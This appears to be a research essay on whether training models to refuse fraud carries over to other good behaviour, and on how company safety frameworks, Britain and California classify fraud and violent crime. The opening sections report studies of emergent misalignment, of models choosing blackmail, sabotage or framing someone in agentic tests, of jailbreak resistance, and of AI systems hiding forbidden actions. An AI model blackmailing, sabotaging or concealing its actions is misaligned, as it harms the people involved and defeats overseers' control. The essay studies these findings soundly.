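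Later experiments found effects of very different sizes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The rate was generally highest on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training material. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models on 168 questions from outside the training subjects, asking each question eight times. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the model fine-tuned on medical data, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports.

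But the effect is easy to suppress. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary chat data into the training of six models on similar bad advice, and as a result only one became significantly misaligned, at 18% (±8 points). Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment from their insecure-code model with 200 harmless examples. A commercial model learns from very varied material, so a few bad examples about fraud would probably affect it less than these experiments suggest.

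All of these researchers taught models bad behaviour, mostly of a kind that would hurt an unsuspecting user. A model that writes a scam script instead gives the user what they want, and the harm falls on someone else. Casper's argument also depends on good behaviour spreading as bad behaviour does, and the experiments don't settle whether it does.

### Good behaviour spreads less predictably

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude behaves well when it has an unethical way to reach its goal. They put Claude in charge of a task in a fictional organisation, where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

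They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a dataset almost three times as large lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not improve behaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases before release, almost never chose blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

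Training on a different kind of example improved the model's behaviour in a wider range of situations. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma, perhaps with a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules, and Claude gave careful advice but faced no temptation itself. With only 3 million tokens (small pieces of text) of this advice, the model did as well on the test as it had with about 85 million tokens of temptation scenarios, and it did better on the audits. The quality of the explanations was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

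These results suggest that a developer should explain to a model why cheating a pensioner is wrong, as well as train it to recognise and decline scam scripts. That is an extrapolation, because the advice conversations were not refusals of criminal requests. If it holds, the benefit would come from teaching general principles, and fraud would be one of many subjects a developer could use to teach them.

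Kutasov and colleagues came closer to testing refusals in another part of their work. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models against harmful behaviour, it used ordinary chats for nearly all of that training. Claude could still choose blackmail when it acted as an agent with access to tools such as email, which Kutasov and colleagues attribute mainly to the shortage of agentic examples in the training. They then took training chats in which users made harmful requests, left the requests unchanged, and added descriptions of tools that Claude did not need, along with more varied background instructions. Including some of these chats in training made the model improve slightly but noticeably faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

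This is probably the best evidence for Casper's view as it applies to crime. Training on harmful requests from users helped reduce a model's own misconduct, at least when the training was varied enough. But the requests covered many topics, so the result does not show how much the ones about fraud or theft contributed. The tests also measured whether Claude would do wrong on its own initiative, not whether a model that refuses scam scripts becomes better at refusing to help a weapon-maker.

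Fixes for a single known problem can hold up well in new conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods against ten failures, one at a time. One was giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Developers can therefore hope to train refusals that work against new jailbreaks, but it is less clear that fixing one failure helps much with a different one.

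Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had reported their successes seven months earlier, on older models. The two accounts are compatible if some training carries over and developers cannot yet reliably predict which. A cautious company that trains its model to refuse fraud would assume that the training affects only how the model handles fraud, and would still test its behaviour in other areas.

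Lindsey does support Casper in another way. The team has moved towards present-day safety work, partly because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and the causes need investigating. Researchers evidently expect to learn from harm that is already happening. But those incidents began with unwanted actions by the AI, not with a person's request for something like a scam script.

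In a more direct experiment, researchers could train one copy of a model to refuse requests about fraud, theft and stalking, give a second copy the same training with explanations of why these crimes are wrong, and leave a third unchanged. They would then test all three on requests for help with weapons and on temptations like blackmail. If the first two copies did no better than the third, fraud would still be a harm under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but people who worry mainly about extinction would have less reason to work on it.

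## Where company frameworks and governments draw the line

AI companies separate the harms that can hold up a model's release from those they handle by other means in their frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks and lists the threats each one covers. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come up repeatedly, but none of the twelve entries mentions fraud.

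### How a risk gets into a framework

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains this choice most fully. The Forum is an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It considers frameworks most valuable for risks that share four features.

One feature is heightened marginal risk, meaning the model adds danger beyond what search engines and other existing tools already make possible. It might, for example, let an unskilled person build a chemical weapon that used to require a state's resources. The harm should also be severe and large in scale. The Forum has no standard figure for this, but it mentions severe harm to many people or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars. There should be a credible pathway from the model to the harm, even if the outcome is unlikely. The last feature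 is velocity or irreversibility, meaning the harm could come too fast for developers to react or could be impossible to undo.

The Forum finds growing agreement on three domains that fit this description: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyber threats, such as attacks on critical infrastructure; and advanced autonomous behaviour, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human intentions or rapidly improves itself.

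Some frameworks cover more harms. According to METR, Cohere's includes child sexual exploitation, and NVIDIA's includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. But covering more harms does not guarantee firmer commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The criteria concern the management of catastrophic risk, so Cohere may still handle everyday harms well.

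### What counts as severe

Of the three leading developers, only OpenAI puts numbers on the harm its framework is meant to prevent. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI handles lesser harms through what it calls its wider "safety stack", which includes the usage rules and investigations that apply to scammers. When OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

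The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with no numerical threshold. It gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its *Usage Policy*, which forbids the scam script, and to its research on AI's effects on society.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also gives no figure. It covers CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the risks of misaligned models and automated AI research, while Google's general responsibility and safety practices cover the rest. The category closest to fraud is harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind defines as the misuse of a highly manipulative model in ways that could reasonably cause large-scale harm. A model that could persuade millions of people to hand over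 their savings might qualify, but one that writes a phone script for a single scammer would not.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier to its framework to cover risks that are significant but less than severe. So far, the company has used it only for CBRN risks and for risks from misalignment and automated AI research, not for ordinary crime.

OpenAI has moved persuasion in the other direction. In April 2025, the company removed it from its framework because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules on model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Most of this is trust and safety work. A year later, the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators included a category for the same kind of harm, harmful manipulation. The company still thought monitoring after release might suit this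 risk better than testing beforehand.

### A million thefts of $20,000

Fraud has at least one of the Forum's features, a credible pathway to harm, because criminals already use chatbots for scams. By contrast, developers have to estimate the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons from limited evidence.

Marginal risk is harder to judge. People ran scams long before chatbots, and a competent fraudster can write a script unaided. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, shows reported losses from internet crime rising from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. They doubled again by 2025, but more slowly. Reported losses depend on many things besides technology, but the totals give no obvious sign that chatbots sped up the growth.

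A model could still add risk by making fraud cheaper. The FBI reports that organised groups in Southeast Asia run many cryptocurrency investment scams using trafficking victims as forced labour. If a model can hold thousands of different conversations at once, such a group can reach more targets without more workers. OpenAI's framework allows for this argument. It requires a tracked risk to be "net new", and an outcome can qualify if existing tools could not have achieved it at the same scale or cost.

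Severity depends on whether one adds up the harm to all the victims. Suppose criminals use AI to commit a million frauds of $20,000 each. No single fraud is a catastrophe in the Forum's sense, but together they cost $20 billion, roughly the scale of economic damage the Forum has in mind. That total would still fall far short of OpenAI's bar, since reaching $200 billion would take ten million such frauds.

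The illustration is close to what Americans report for all internet crime. In 2025 the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints with an average loss of $20,699, for a total of $20.877 billion. It labelled 22,364 of these complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. People aged 60 or over filed only 3,143 of the AI-related complaints but reported $352 million of the losses.

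These figures don't measure how much fraud language models cause. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI, so it covers cloned voices and fake videos as well as chatbot scripts, and could include a scam that merely promised profits from an AI trading program. The label may also miss cases, because many victims never find out how a criminal wrote a message. The FBI itself suggests this, pointing out that investment scams cost over $8 billion altogether and that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap between the two sums is not evidence for it, because plenty of investment scams need no AI.

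The label also cannot show whether AI made a fraud possible or increased the victim's loss. AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $40,000, close to the average of about $39,000 for all complaints the FBI classes as cyber-enabled fraud. There is no trend to examine yet, because the FBI's comparison for older victims has no AI figures before 2025.

Fraud fits the Forum's remaining feature least well. A pensioner may never recover stolen savings, but a million frauds take place over months or years, so banks, police and AI companies can notice the early ones and respond while total losses are still growing. One FBI operation against cryptocurrency investment scams, for example, has prevented an estimated $500 million or more in losses since 2024. An engineered pandemic might not leave time for this kind of response.

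### Exceptional measures for exceptional risks

The Forum defends the narrow scope by arguing that ordinary risk management is adequate for most harms. A framework adds more scrutiny and sometimes requires a company to stop developing or releasing a model until adequate safeguards are in place. That makes sense when a mistake would be irreversible. OpenAI similarly says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and Google DeepMind (2025) gives the same reason.

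There is also a practical reason. Almost any model that writes fluently can help a fraudster, so a company that promised not to release a model until it had nearly eliminated that help would have to withdraw its products or break its promise. Breaking it would also make the company's promise about bioweapons less believable.

The Forum also suggests that countries broadly agree about extreme risks, whereas culture may shape how people see other risks from AI. This argument is weaker for fraud. Culture does shape views of offensive jokes, and perhaps of political bias, but it is hard to think of a government that approves of defrauding pensioners.

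The main objection to the narrow scope is that harm which builds up gradually gets weaker safeguards than the same amount of harm in a single event. The frameworks support this objection. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining robust classifiers, limiting exemptions to trusted users, and rewarding people who find ways around its defences. Before OpenAI releases a model with comparable abilities, an internal safety group must review a report on the safeguards. None of the three frameworks sets a level of skill at fraud that would trigger these steps, except possibly Google DeepMind's, through its category of harmful manipulation.

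Weaker safeguards may still be right, since a strict filter would block far more honest requests about money than about nerve agents. Google DeepMind also says it applies many of the same protections to models that pose no severe risk. The documents therefore show that companies' promises differ, but they do not measure how well each kind of refusal works.

The objection is more persuasive about who tracks the total risk. If each company asks only how much risk its own latest model adds, many small additions can go unnoticed. The Forum describes a version of this problem, "risk creep", in which developers compare each model with others on the market, so every release can look like a small step even as the total danger rises. A fixed baseline avoids this, and OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example. But a company's framework gives it no reason to apply such a baseline to fraud.

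Companies could also miss a new kind of large-scale fraud because they are not looking for one. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. They concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyberattacks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

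### Britain puts fraud beside bioweapons

The British government counts both crime and national security as AI security concerns. On 14 February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks as serious risks with security implications. It also introduced a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was how to prevent abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

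The institute's new remit is narrower than the broad conception of AI safety, because it does not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament in the statement *AI Security Institute* that some of that work would go to a government competition for ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and to separate work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check that they are adopting AI safely and responsibly.

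Fraud is firmly within the institute's remit, even though the institute no longer has "safety" in its name. Kyle said that its work would not change and that the new name better reflected its existing priorities, but the announcement also included a new criminal misuse team. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) justified the change partly by public expectations and partly by a clear rise in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. The second reason supports work on weapons and cyberattacks better than work on fraud, because a model can assist fraud without those capabilities.

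The British approach shows that the same experts can study bioweapons and scams without treating them as equally dangerous. It leaves open who should prevent the scams, since the institute does research and tests models but does not ban users, freeze payments or arrest anyone.

### California asks who commits the theft

California's line is closer to the companies' own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the state's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework and describe how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

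OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets the law. It combines Californian and European requirements, so its wording is only a guide to the statute. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The $1 billion threshold is hundreds of times lower than the financial threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic keeps its own definition of catastrophe separate from the legal one and addresses the law in another document.

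Fifty thousand frauds of $20,000 each would total $1 billion. But if thousands of unconnected criminals commit them, they are not a single incident, so the $1 billion threshold does not apply, however large the total.

OpenAI's framework mentions theft, but under loss of control, a category that includes autonomous conduct by an AI system that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A model that empties bank accounts on its own initiative could therefore fall within the framework. A model that explains to a human thief how to steal the same amount would not, unless it contributed to a large enough incident in another category, such as a cyberattack.

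The distinction exists because a model that steals without instructions is out of its developer's control, and the next incident could be much worse. When a person commits the theft, police can arrest them and the developer can close their account. AI agents make the distinction harder to apply. Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to raise money from pensioners and then leaves it alone for a month. The agent chooses the victims, makes the calls and collects the payments, but the criminal goal is the fraudster's. OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether this is autonomous theft or ordinary help to a thief. It is also uncertain whether 50,000 calls by one agent would count as a single incident.

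### Violence below the threshold

Violent crime is even harder to fit into these schemes, because money is a poor measure of it. Harassment or stalking accounted for 763 of the AI-related complaints the FBI received in 2025, or about one in 29. The victims reported losing $1.4 million, about one in every 600 dollars lost across all AI-related complaints. But the FBI defines this offence partly by the fear and distress it would cause a reasonable person, which a dollar total doesn't measure.

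The thresholds for deaths also exclude most violence, since they start at more than 50 deaths in OpenAI's legal framework and in the thousands in its *Preparedness Framework*. If someone uses a chatbot to plan the murder of a former partner, the company relies on its usage rules, its monitoring and its power to close the account.

Those tools work best when the offender depends on the service. A scam network that uses the service for translation may lose that help when its accounts are closed, at least until it opens new ones. But a stalker may already have the victim's address, and once the account is closed, the company can no longer see what the stalker is planning. The company also has to decide whether to warn the police.

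Content moderation can help in cases such as sexual extortion, but it needs support. Offenders threaten to publish intimate images unless the victim sends money or more images. In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre received more than 75,000 submissions about this crime, with or without AI. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 of them and reported total losses of only $1.3 million, so a financial threshold would give the abuse of these young people very low priority. Still, there is an established place to send such cases, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, to which the FBI's centre referred more than 5,700 submissions involving minors.

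No equally specialised body receives reports of threats to an adult's life, and the company must judge from a conversation whether the user means it. Calling the police too readily exposes novelists and people in distress to investigation, while waiting for certainty may allow someone to be killed. According to OpenAI's legal framework, staff check whether the law requires them to report an incident and whether any other outreach is advisable. When the law doesn't require a report, the company decides whether to contact anyone. Content moderation can deal adequately with violent crime only if the people who close accounts also have the training and authority to make that decision quickly.
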